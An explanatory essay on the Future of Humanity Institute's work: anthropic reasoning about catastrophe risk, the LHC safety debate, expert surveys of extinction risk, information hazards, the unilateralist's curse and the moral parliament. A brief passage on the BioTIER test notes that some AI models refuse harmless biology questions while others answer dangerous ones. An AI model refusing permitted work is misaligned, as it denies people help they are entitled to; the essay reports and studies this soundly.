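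### Whose values?

Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher at FHI, and Luke Kemp, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, criticised their own field in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that the study of extinction had become mixed up with a moral outlook they called the "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism, the utilitarian adding-up of lives and a focus on the far future. In their view, most people don't share this outlook, and the few researchers who do are not representative of the people whose future they discuss.

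The 2013 definition gives critics good evidence. If ten billion people lived peacefully on Earth for a billion years after permanently giving up advanced technology, Bostrom would call this permanent stagnation and class it with human extinction. Even the Earth-bound future behind his 10¹⁶ lives would probably count for him as a catastrophe, since it would achieve only a minute fraction of the 10⁵² lives he thought possible. His grid places ageing in the same column as genocide, which makes sense to a transhumanist but would surprise many other people. The 2002 paper also listed "dysgenic" pressures among the threats to humanity's potential, which fits the later charge of eugenics, although Bostrom thought these pressures would act too slowly to matter.

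He had conceded in 2013 that the concept of existential risk is partly a matter of values. He wrote that the same is true of democracy, yet everyone can see that a jar of pebbles is not a democracy. He also argued that people who are unsure what to value should be especially keen to avoid existential catastrophe, because later generations can act on better values only if they still have the choice. This is a strong reason to prevent extinction or a permanent tyranny. It is a weaker reason to prevent a society from giving up advanced technology after long thought, because its members would say they had made that kind of choice.

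Bostrom also thought it plausible that most people would support reducing existential risk if they deliberated about it. He is probably right about extinction, but Cremer and Kemp wanted the public to have a say in the decision, not just to have its answer predicted.

They were also concerned about what governments might do to prevent such a great loss. In 2002, Bostrom had argued that if a country refused to regulate a technology that would very probably destroy humanity, other states might have a duty to attack it first. By 2013 he was warning that leaders could use speculative risks to justify aggression, oppressive security services and limits on civil liberties, and that this could increase existential risk overall.

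Cremer and Kemp proposed studying extinction separately from the question of which future would be best. Researchers would lose very little by doing this for pandemics and asteroids. The separation is much harder to make for a superintelligence that keeps everyone alive but pursues the wrong goals, because calling that outcome a catastrophe requires some view of what the future should contain.

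## How can the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe be estimated?

Insurers estimate the chance of a flood largely by counting past floods. This method doesn't work for human extinction, because anyone alive to do the counting will find no past cases, however high the risk.

This is an observation selection effect, a type of bias that Bostrom had studied for his doctorate. His 2002 book *Anthropic Bias* opens with a simpler example. If a fishing net has six-inch holes, catching only large fish is little evidence of how many small fish are in the pond. Our existence may filter the evidence in a similar way, because a planet that has lost all its observers has no one left to record what happened.

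FHI's researchers tried to correct for this bias. They also asked how far to trust a calculation about an unprecedented event, and in 2008 they polled experts at a conference.

### A bound from Earth's late formation

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) considered events that would destroy or sterilise a whole planet. Some were familiar, such as giant asteroid impacts and nearby exploding stars. Others came from speculative physics. A tiny black hole might swallow the Earth, or a "strangelet", a clump of hypothetical matter, might convert everything it touched into more of itself. If empty space is not in its lowest-energy state, a bubble of lower-energy space could also form and expand at the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. Physicists call this vacuum decay.

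Tegmark and Bostrom thought that life's survival on Earth for nearly four billion years gave false comfort about how rare such events are. Even if a typical region of space were sterilised every 10,000 years, they argued, any observers would still find themselves in a region that had escaped.

They therefore looked for evidence that didn't depend on our own luck. Every planet from Mercury to Neptune has survived for 4.6 billion years, astronomers have seen intact planets crossing the faces of other stars, and many stars are more than 10 billion years old. If black holes or strangelets often destroyed such bodies, we would probably have noticed. But this doesn't work for vacuum decay, because the bubble travels at the speed of light and would reach us at the same moment as the light from any planets it had destroyed.

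For vacuum decay, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Let τ be the average time before a region of space is destroyed. The chance that a region survives for a time *t* is then

e^(−t/τ).

Suppose that equal numbers of habitable planets formed 5 and 9 billion years after the Big Bang. If τ is one billion years, the later planets can form only if their region survives an extra 4 billion years, and the probability of that is e⁻⁴, or about 2%. Observers on early planets would outnumber observers on late ones by about 55 to one, so we should be surprised to find ourselves on a late one. If τ is 10 billion years, the ratio is only about 1.5 to one, and Earth's formation date is unremarkable.

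Using a model of when habitable planets formed, they ruled out values of τ below 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence and below 1.1 billion with 99.9% confidence. Sterilising events therefore happen at most about once per billion years. A physicists' report for the Brookhaven laboratory in New York had suggested that nature triggers any dangerous particle collisions at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do. Dividing the limit on the natural rate by 1,000 put the risk from accelerators at no more than one in a trillion (10⁻¹²) per year.

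The bound leaves out most of what worried FHI. It excludes nuclear war, engineered diseases and any other danger that depends on human technology, as well as natural disasters that would kill every human but leave the planet habitable.

Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, found a serious error in the first version. Kent (2005) pointed out in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the date argument works only if a catastrophe can prevent a planet from forming as well as destroy it afterwards. An asteroid can't hit a planet that doesn't exist yet. For dangers of that kind, planets that formed early and late have the same chance of surviving their first 4.6 billion years, so the date of Earth's formation is no evidence of how likely those dangers are. In the revised paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent and rely on the date only for vacuum decay.

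Kent also disputed the accelerator figure. On cautious assumptions, the Brookhaven report supported a factor of only 10, not 1,000, and nobody had shown that the odds against those assumptions were close to a trillion to one. He also rejected the description of a one-in-a-trillion risk as "reassuringly small", because the loss would include all future generations. That risk means 0.006 expected deaths a year among the six billion people then alive, but 10,000 a year with the 10¹⁶ future lives that Bostrom later used.

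### The anthropic shadow

Less destructive events raise a subtler problem, because some observers survive them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that the historical record makes such events look rarer than they are. Ćirković had sketched the idea in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007).

Let *P* be the probability that a catastrophe happens in some period, and *Q* the probability that observers survive it or evolve despite it. Imagine 100 planets like Earth, with P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1. The catastrophe strikes 50 of them and spares observers on five. Another 50 planets escape altogether. That leaves 55 planets with observers, and only five of these have the catastrophe in their past. In general, the share is

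PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

In this example the estimate is 0.05/0.55, or about 9%, although the true probability was 50%. Ćirković and colleagues called the true probability divided by the estimate the overconfidence factor, which is 5.5 here. It grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero, so they concluded that we should have no confidence in estimates based on history for events that would certainly kill everyone.

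They expected the bias to be worst for dangers that people estimate mainly from traces on Earth, and supervolcanoes were their best example. The eruption of Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago may have cut the human population to about 1,000, although archaeologists have since found signs that some groups in Africa came through it well. The bias is less of a problem for asteroids because telescopes can count the ones still in orbit. Astronomers can also estimate the chance of a collision with a passing star from the movements of nearby stars, which are evidence that doesn't depend on Earth having survived.

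### Thomas's reply

Thomas, the philosopher who reworked the simulation argument, argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the shadow should make essentially no difference to our estimates. Thomas accepts the formula but thinks Ćirković and colleagues drew the wrong conclusion from it. They worked out what survivors would probably see if the danger were high, but estimating the danger requires reasoning from what survivors see to how high the danger is.

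Suppose that Earth has been through 11 periods with one supervolcanic eruption, so the observed rate is one in 11, or 9%. If the shadow argument is right, the true probability could easily be 50%. The chance of getting a record with *k* eruptions in *n* periods, all of them survived, is proportional to

Pᵏ × (1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × Qᵏ.

The term Qᵏ is the same for every value of *P*, so it doesn't affect how the values compare. With one eruption in 11 periods, the rest of the expression is about 72 times larger when *P* is 1/11 than when it is 1/2. The record is therefore strong evidence for 1/11 over 1/2, just as it would be if nobody's survival were at stake.

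The shadow argument is wrong because it leaves out how few planets would have survived this long. With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, observers have a 55% chance of getting through each period, so only about one planet in 700 would get through 11. Observers on those few planets would indeed see a misleadingly quiet history. But a planet's long survival is good evidence that it was never so dangerous. Thomas compares the mistake to base-rate neglect, as when a doctor interprets a test result without considering how common the disease is.

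Thomas tests the intuition that our own survival must be different by imagining a Martian who has watched Earth's history from a safe distance. She could have seen humanity die out, so she can clearly treat its survival as evidence. A human with the same facts differs from her only in knowing "I am on Earth", which is not evidence about volcanoes. The fishing net example gives the same result if someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, because its large holes are then evidence that there are no small fish.

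This reasoning simplifies Tegmark and Bostrom's calculation for vacuum decay and gives a more reassuring answer. If τ were below about 4.5 billion years, our region would have had less than a 5% chance of lasting the 13.7 billion years it has. Their lower limit on τ, at the same level of confidence, was 2.5 billion years.

Two online posts had reached similar conclusions earlier. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* uses nuclear war as an example. Suppose we think the Cold War was equally likely to have had a 99% or a 10% chance of killing everyone. Survival was 90 times as likely in the safer case, so the probability of the more dangerous one falls from 50% to about 1.1%.

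Defenders of the anthropic shadow could reply that the universe may contain a vast number of inhabited planets. Some of these would survive however dangerous the universe was, so somebody's survival is no evidence of safety. But we know specifically that this planet survived. In 2022, *Against Anthropic Shadow* found that the reply could work only with a strange and hard-to-define choice of which observers to count.

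Thomas's own argument also depends on a disputed premise, that people should normally match their confidence to the known chances, even when an event affects how many people will ever live. He defended this rule in *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (2021). Some philosophers instead treat a person as a random draw from all the observers who ever exist, which can lead to different probabilities. The answers then depend on who counts as an observer, which is unsettled. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, argue that this choice doesn't matter as long as the group is large enough, but they leave the formal theory for later. Thomas still seems to have the stronger case, because the shadow also disappears in the nuclear example, which uses the random-draw assumption.

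### What our survival tells us

By 2019, researchers connected with FHI were treating humanity's long survival as useful evidence. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, started from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes were one in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be about

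e^(−200,000/14,000) ≈ 0.0000006,

or less than one in a million. The real risk is therefore almost certainly lower. They thought it was probably below one in 87,000 a year, or about 0.1% per century, and lower still if the record includes earlier members of the genus *Homo*.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues worried that selection effects might bias their estimate. If a species needs a long time to become capable of science, any species that studies its own past will find a long one, even if its risk of extinction was high. They tested several models of this effect and usually found little bias. If extinction were very likely each year and the time needed for science varied, the few species that succeeded would mostly have done so unusually early, so their histories would be short, unlike ours. The bias was severe only if science always took close to a fixed time, which they considered implausible.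 Thomas argues that there is no bias even in that case, because surviving a long fixed wait would also be evidence that the risk is low. The philosophical dispute makes little practical difference to this estimate.

The bound covers only dangers that our ancestors also faced. Surviving 200,000 years without nuclear weapons or engineered viruses doesn't show that people can survive with them. For a new technology, the best available estimate often comes from a theoretical argument, which may be wrong.

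### When the argument itself may be wrong

Suppose that a careful scientific report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued that a reader shouldn't simply adopt that number. The report gives the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the soundness of the argument. Then

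P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The report estimates only P(X | A). Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The corrected risk is about one in a million, 1,000 times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error. The correction hardly matters for larger risks, since adding one in a million to an estimate of 10% makes no practical difference.

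To estimate how often scientific arguments fail, Ord and colleagues looked at how often journals retract, or formally withdraw, papers. In a large biomedical database, about six in 100,000 papers had been retracted. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if readers examined every journal as closely as the leading ones. Some retractions are due to fraud, but many wrong papers are never retracted, so the researchers treated such rates as a lower bound on serious error. They acknowledged that papers in physics, the subject of the next part of their paper, might be more reliable than those in medicine.

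They divided a scientific argument into a theory, a model that applies the theory to a particular case, and the calculations. The chance that everything is in order is

P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C),

where *T* and *M* mean that the theory and model are adequate for the purpose, and *C* that the calculations are correct.

Risk analysts often discuss uncertainty about their models and the numbers they put into them. Ord and colleagues wanted them also to consider that the background theory, or the arithmetic, might be wrong. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years from the rate at which it was cooling, but his theory left out the heat from radioactive decay, which was then unknown. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, understood the physics, but their model omitted reactions involving one form of lithium. The bomb exploded with a force of 15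 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error in which one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

### The Large Hadron Collider

In 2008, the European physics laboratory CERN was about to switch on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the most powerful particle accelerator yet built. Some critics feared it would create a black hole that would consume the Earth. CERN's safety group answered them in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008).

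Their main argument was that similar collisions already happen in nature. Since the Earth formed, over 3 × 10²² cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have struck its atmosphere with more energy than the LHC's collisions. Each of the LHC's two main detectors would record about 10¹⁷ collisions, so the Earth has already been through the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes. All the stars in the visible universe have together been through the equivalent of about 10³¹ programmes.

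The comparison with cosmic rays isn't perfect. When a cosmic ray hits the Earth, anything it creates keeps moving at enormous speed and might pass straight through. Two LHC beams collide head-on, so their products can be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to trap them. Giddings and Mangano (2008) therefore used several layers of argument to defend the collider's safety in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*.

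They began with the standard expectation that the LHC would make no black holes at all, or that any it made would vanish in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Stephen Hawking had predicted in the 1970s that black holes lose energy by giving off radiation, and several independent lines of reasoning support his prediction. If Hawking was wrong and the holes were stable, most would carry an electric charge. Charged holes created by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and Sun long ago, yet both still exist. This argument would fail if the holes lost their charge without evaporating, but the two processes depend on similar physics.

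Giddings and Mangano then assumed that the holes were stable and neutral. The LHC could make black holes only if space had extra dimensions that strengthened gravity at short distances. If this strengthening stopped below about 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), a hole would grow too slowly to matter within the Sun's lifetime. If it extended beyond about 15 ångströms, cosmic rays would already have created holes that destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even neutral holes. But astronomers know of many such stars that are over a billion years old. Because the two ranges overlap, these arguments rule out danger in every case.

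Michelangelo Mangano, who had also worked on CERN's review, presented the case at FHI's conference on catastrophic risks that July. He spoke there of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Ord and colleagues objected to numbers like that because, although the physics may well imply them, no one can be that sure of having made no mistake.

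"Probing the Improbable" praised the use of several arguments for the Large Hadron Collider's safety, since each covers some of the cases in which another fails. It was more critical of an earlier calculation about strangelets at Brookhaven, which used about 30 steps to put the risk below two in a billion a year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated limit on the risk.

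For the LHC, they asked what a reader would have to believe to accept the risk. Destroying the Earth would kill 6.5 billion people, without counting future generations. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths, then

P(X | not A) × P(not A) must be below 1,000 / 6.5 billion ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷.

Even if the safety case had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it too bold to assume a chance that low without further argument. They concluded that the safety report "should not be the final word" and called for a review by people from several disciplines, though they didn't claim that the LHC was dangerous.

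The weak point in their case is the 0.15% chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, and a mistake in a paper about black holes does little to make it likely that one will destroy the planet. If we put that chance at one in a million, the expected deaths fall from 1,000 to less than one. The formula shows that this number matters but doesn't help much in estimating it. Ord and colleagues replied to the related complaint that their method would forbid even dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of a way for a pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it seems no riskier than holding on to it. Physicists had described possible ways for the LHC to cause a disaster, even if they didn't believe in them.

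Their request for outside reviewers was reasonable. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) reports that all five members of CERN's safety group came from its own theory division, though the published review lists one of them at a Moscow institute. An earlier safety panel in 2003 had at least been presented as independent.

Ord and colleagues' best example of a hidden flaw in this field is now in doubt. They pointed out that Brookhaven's collider had run for five years on a safety case that ignored observation selection effects, until Tegmark and Bostrom noticed. If Thomas is right, the original reasoning from the survival of the Earth and Moon was sound in this respect, and the correction was mistaken. That would still support the general point that flaws in such arguments can go unnoticed. Able people published the correction in *Nature*, Kent found a different error in it within weeks, and nearly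 20 years passed before Thomas set out the full case against it.

The LHC started regular operation in late 2009. *Microscopic Black Hole Events in Future Hadron Colliders* (2024) reports that its searches have found no microscopic black holes. That is evidence against the theories that allowed them, at least at the energies reached so far. The Earth's survival adds very little evidence, since even people who put the risk at one in a million expected it to survive. Physicists have repeated the safety analysis for a proposed collider about seven times as powerful.

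### Asking the experts

For most of the dangers that FHI studied, there was neither a long record nor a well-tested theory. At the conference where Mangano spoke, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants for their best guesses about disasters before 2100. The median answers were:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
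|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | not asked | not asked | 19% |

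Participants' median estimates were the same for the chance that AI would kill a billion people and the chance that it would cause human extinction, which suggests that they expected an AI disaster of that size to kill everyone. They thought a natural pandemic was equally likely to kill a billion people, but 100 times less likely to cause extinction.

Bostrom cited the survey's 19% estimate in 2013 and compared it with a figure from the British government's Stern Review on climate change. For its economic calculations, the review had assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, or about 9.5% over a century. That was a modelling assumption, so it does little to confirm the survey's estimate.

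Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, which would push the medians up if some people meant zero. They also warned of unpacking bias, the tendency to give a higher total when a question lists many separate causes. They didn't report how many people replied. The participants had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophe, and experts on asteroids or nuclear weapons had no special knowledge of AI. The survey is weak evidence of the actual risk, though it is a useful record of what this group believed in 2008.

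Later surveys were larger and better designed. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. The participants debated for months and earned rewards for persuasive reasoning, but the two groups' estimates barely converged. The experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 6%, and the superforecasters' was 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%.

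AI Impacts, a research group in California, surveyed AI researchers in 2022 and in 2023, when 2,778 replied. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. This matches the 2008 figure, but the question was broader and had no deadline. In both years, the group asked other respondents about the same outcome caused specifically by a failure to control AI. Their median was 10%, although a disaster with one cause can't be more likely than the same disaster from any cause. Many respondents evidently had no settled estimate, and the wording of the question affected their answers.

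No one can yet check the extinction forecasts, but some of the tournament's shorter-term questions have been resolved. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems did so in July 2025. Anyone who expected AI to advance slowly would also have seen less reason to fear it, though this result doesn't prove that the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of extinction risk from AI was too low.

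## How should people act when facts or values are in dispute?

Respondents to FHI's 2008 survey could disagree about the risks without having to act on their views, but a biologist who has found a way to make a virus more dangerous must decide whether to publish, whether or not her colleagues agree about the danger. She may also be unsure which moral theory to follow. Bostrom and his colleagues wrote about both kinds of uncertainty, and about how true information can do harm.

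### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined these hazards as risks that arise when people spread true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He left out lies and mistakes because everyone knows they can hurt people. The 2009 draft opened with a line from Ecclesiastes, "he that increaseth knowledge increaseth sorrow".

He named more than 30 hazards and sorted them in two ways, one of which was by how the information travels. A magic trick illustrates the simplest cases. For the magician, a full diagram of the trick is a data hazard. A hint that it uses a mirror is an idea hazard, because a clever viewer can work out the rest. Telling the audience to watch the magician's left hand is an attention hazard, even though they could already see it.

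People also learn by copying, so a bad example, such as an older cousin with bad table manners, can be a template hazard. A signalling hazard comes from what an action suggests about the person who does it. Able academics may avoid a subject that attracts cranks because colleagues might take them for cranks too. An evocation hazard comes from the way someone presents information. A vivid description of a spider may frighten a person who would read the bare facts calmly.

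Bostrom's other way of sorting was by the kind of harm:

| Harm | Mild illustration |
|---|---|
| A rival gains an advantage | Another applicant knows more and gets the job |
| A market or custom breaks down | Only sellers know which used cars are bad, so buyers offer low prices and owners of good cars don't sell |
| People think or behave worse | People who see a wheel of fortune stop at a high number guess that Africa has more countries |
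| People lose something they value | Bostrom's grandfather hints at the result of a football match that his father plans to watch later |
| A computer system fails or helps someone do harm | An email program makes it too easy to send a reply to a whole address book |
| Progress creates new problems | Better medicine saves infants, and the population outgrows its resources |

Knowledge can even weaken the person who has it. If two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a blindfolded driver has an advantage, because the other driver knows that the blindfolded one can't swerve in time.

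Deferring to others can also mislead a whole group of sensible people. Bostrom imagined hundreds of fans driving to a music festival and reaching a junction where vandals have wrecked the signs. Each driver has a vague memory of the way that is right two times in three. There is a 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 chance that the first two drivers both go the wrong way. If they do, the third driver trusts their choice over his own memory, and so does everyone behind him. If thick fog had hidden the cars ahead, each driver would have relied on his own memory, and about two-thirds of the fans would have arrived.

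Bostrom thought the best response to an information hazard was often to ignore it, because ignorance has dangers of its own and society may still invest too little in knowledge. Censorship can also draw attention to what it hides. The British government's attempt to ban *Spycatcher*, a dull memoir, made it a bestseller. Officials who control secrets gain power from them, which gives them a motive to exaggerate the need for secrecy. When partial information causes the problem, as in the market for used cars, the remedy may be to publish more.

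Bostrom suggested that the best argument for complete openness might itself rest on an information hazard, because norms of honesty are fragile and each convenient exception could weaken them. He didn't choose between openness and restraint. His typology can't settle the question either, because it covers both football results and bomb designs without estimating how common or serious the harms are. It is more useful as a checklist for someone who assumes that publishing is always safe. Bostrom applied it to his own field, admitting that research on existential risk might do more harm than good by pointing out the most effective ways to cause a disaster, though he wrote that "one likes to believe" otherwise.

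### The unilateralist's curse

A decision to publish is especially hard to get right when several people can each make it alone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, a 2013 working paper revised for publication in 2016, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas described a group of well-meaning people who can each act without the others' consent. If any one of them acts, the result affects everyone.

Suppose that five scientists could each publish a result that would do more harm than good. Each judges the matter independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking that publication would be beneficial. The chance that at least one of them publishes is

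1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵ = 1 − 0.59 = 0.41,

or 41%. With 20 scientists it is 88%. None of them has to be selfish or biased. Their average judgement may be very good, but the most optimistic one decides what happens. Economists know a similar problem from auctions as the "winner's curse". The highest bidder is usually the person who most overestimated what the item was worth.

Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, did so thinking a few would do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. A less clear case comes from the late 1970s, when probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works and all of them kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy harmed democracy.

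In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) proposed that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, until the group as a whole no longer acts too often. They called this the principle of conformity and suggested several ways to follow it.

The obvious response to a dispute over facts or values is to share evidence and talk. This may fail if the people involved don't know of each other, still disagree afterwards, or would spread dangerous information by discussing it.

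Another approach is for each person to correct their own estimate. A careful bidder asks what an item is probably worth if everyone else has valued it less, and bids accordingly. A scientist can likewise ask whether publishing is a good idea if all the others have decided against it. In one of the paper's models, the true values of possible projects vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and so do people's errors. Someone deciding alone should go ahead whenever their estimate is above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 for each of two people and to 1 for each of four.

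Few people can do such calculations about real decisions, so Bostrom and colleagues also suggested that people act as the group decides, even if they still disagree. They could follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or imagine how a vote would go. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would help. American microbiologists similarly deferred to the group in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference could agree on safety rules.

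The five scientists show how much difference the rule makes. Assume that each also has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a beneficial publication:

| Rule | Harmful result published | Beneficial result withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may publish | 41% | 0.001% |
| The tallest decides | 10% | 10% |
| Majority vote | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Everyone must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

The last row shows the same curse in reverse, where any one member of a group can block an action. Bostrom and colleagues gave the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can block a resolution. Under their principle, people should be slower to use a veto as well as slower to act alone, so it doesn't always favour inaction. The good result for voting depends on people judging independently. If the scientists copy the first one to speak, they are in the same position as the drivers at the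 junction.

### Galileo and Ellsberg

The obvious objection is that much human progress came from people who ignored the majority. The 2013 version admitted that the principle seemed to tell Galileo to obey the Church and stop promoting the view that the Earth goes round the Sun, and called this "embarrassing for our argumentation". The published version drops Galileo, as the 2020 LessWrong post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out, but keeps the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War. Most officials with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them.

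Bostrom and colleagues replied that people may remember the dissenters who were right and forget the ones who did damage. They also suggested that the imaginary vote could include outsiders, many of whom would have supported Ellsberg. Widening the vote gives dissenters too much freedom, because someone who wants to act can usually think of an electorate that would approve. It also does little to justify Galileo's dissent, since most of his contemporaries would probably have sided with the Church.

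Their better reply was that two biases can cancel out. If scholars in the past deferred too much to authority, the curse may have helped by pushing the other way. Scientists now win prizes for originality, so they may need that correction less, and the curse may do more harm. But they conceded in the 2013 version that where people are still too deferential, removing only the curse could make things worse. Following the principle therefore requires knowing roughly how conformist a group already is, and neither version offers a way to measure that.

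### Publishing biology and AI in 2026

The term "information hazard" is now common in debates about AI and biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists such hazards among the reasons it is hard to measure how much AI helps people make biological weapons. A realistic study might break the law or produce knowledge that is dangerous to share, so researchers often use harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. This makes it harder to determine how much caution is necessary, and the size of the danger remains very uncertain.

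Much of the debate is about how narrow the restrictions should be. *BioTIER* (2026) presents a test of whether AI models refuse the right biological questions. It separates the very few topics that could lead to catastrophe from the wider body of useful biology, because some models answer dangerous questions while others refuse harmless ones. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) also supports controls on exceptionally dangerous procedures but warns that broad suppression could hold back medicine and defensive research.

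The unilateralist's curse also arises in cases where people don't use the name. In August 2026, *Science* published a study in which researchers used AI to design new viruses. The viruses infect only the bacterium *E. coli*, and the researchers had not trained their model on viruses that infect plants or animals. But these precautions were largely voluntary, Pappas writes in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* The model is open-source, and others have already adapted it for new tasks. If many laboratories can do such work, one that misjudges the danger may be enough to cause harm.

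*A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends that institutions and journals review risky papers before submission and remove or delay some details of the methods. This is a form of deference to institutions, but it works only if authors wait for the review. The virus study appeared online as a preprint in September 2025, 11 months before the journal published it. Pappas describes another proposal, which would limit access to the most dangerous training data, much as high-security laboratories limit access to Ebola.

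In *The time window before biological AI spreads*, Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) recommend holding back AI models with worrying biological abilities while independent experts examine them. They cite Anthropic's decision to keep its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release while selected defenders used it to find software flaws. Such an embargo gives people time to share evidence before anyone acts, but a competing developer can end it by releasing a similar model.

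### A parliament of moral theories

People who agree on every fact may still not know what is right. Expected value is of limited help here, because moral theories have no common unit. It isn't clear how many units of happiness equal one broken promise. Under some theories, there is also nothing that people should always maximise.

Bostrom suggested a different approach in 2006 and developed it with Ord. He described it informally in January 2009, and *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gave it a full academic treatment. A person imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain, trade votes and propose compromises, then vote. They believe a lottery will decide the result, so an option with 30% of the votes would have a 30% chance of winning. In fact, the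 option with the most votes wins. This belief gives even a large majority a reason to bargain with small parties.

Newberry and Ord use the example of Kira, who is choosing her dinner. She would enjoy pork pie most, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry. She divides her belief among four theories:

| Theory | Kira's confidence | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare matters | 40% | Pork pie |
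| The welfare of vertebrates matters | 30% | Linguine |
| The welfare of all animals matters | 10% | Curry |
| Eating pork is always wrong | 20% | Linguine or curry |

If Kira follows the likeliest theory, she eats the pie, although she is 60% confident that eating it is wrong. The result also depends on how she divides up the theories. Suppose someone is 90% sure of utilitarianism, split equally among ten versions, and 10% sure of egoism. Each version of utilitarianism has only 9%, so egoism is the likeliest theory. In a parliament, the ten groups of utilitarians can vote together.

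Newberry and Ord think Kira's parliament would most plausibly choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it. But the human-welfare delegates like it least, so they have no reason to support it unless they get something in return.

A second decision could provide that. Suppose Kira must also choose between donating to a hospital and donating to an animal sanctuary. Of the parliament's 100 delegates, the 40 who represent human welfare want pie and the hospital, while the other 60 have settled on curry and want the sanctuary. The human-welfare delegates value pie at 1 unit more than curry, and the hospital at 10 units more than the sanctuary. The others offer them 15 votes for the hospital in exchange for support on dinner. The human-welfare delegates would give up what they believe is a 40% chance of pie, worth 0.4 units, and expect to gain 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 units, so they accept.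 The others also gain if removing a 40% chance of pork matters more to them than a drop of 15 percentage points in the sanctuary's chances. Kira eats curry, and the hospital wins by 55 votes to 45. If the delegates had known that the majority always wins, the 60 could have won both votes without offering anything.

In this trade, each side uses only its own scale of value, so nobody has to compare units across theories. The main rival approach scores every option under each theory, multiplies the scores by the theories' probabilities and adds them up. It needs a common scale, and a very unlikely theory can dominate the total if it assigns high enough stakes, as in Pascal's mugging. In a parliament, assigning extreme stakes does not give a theory more delegates.

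Newberry and Ord also showed that the rival methods resemble parliaments with different rules. Following the most likely theory is like giving the largest party absolute power, while adding up weighted scores is like an election in which voters score every option.

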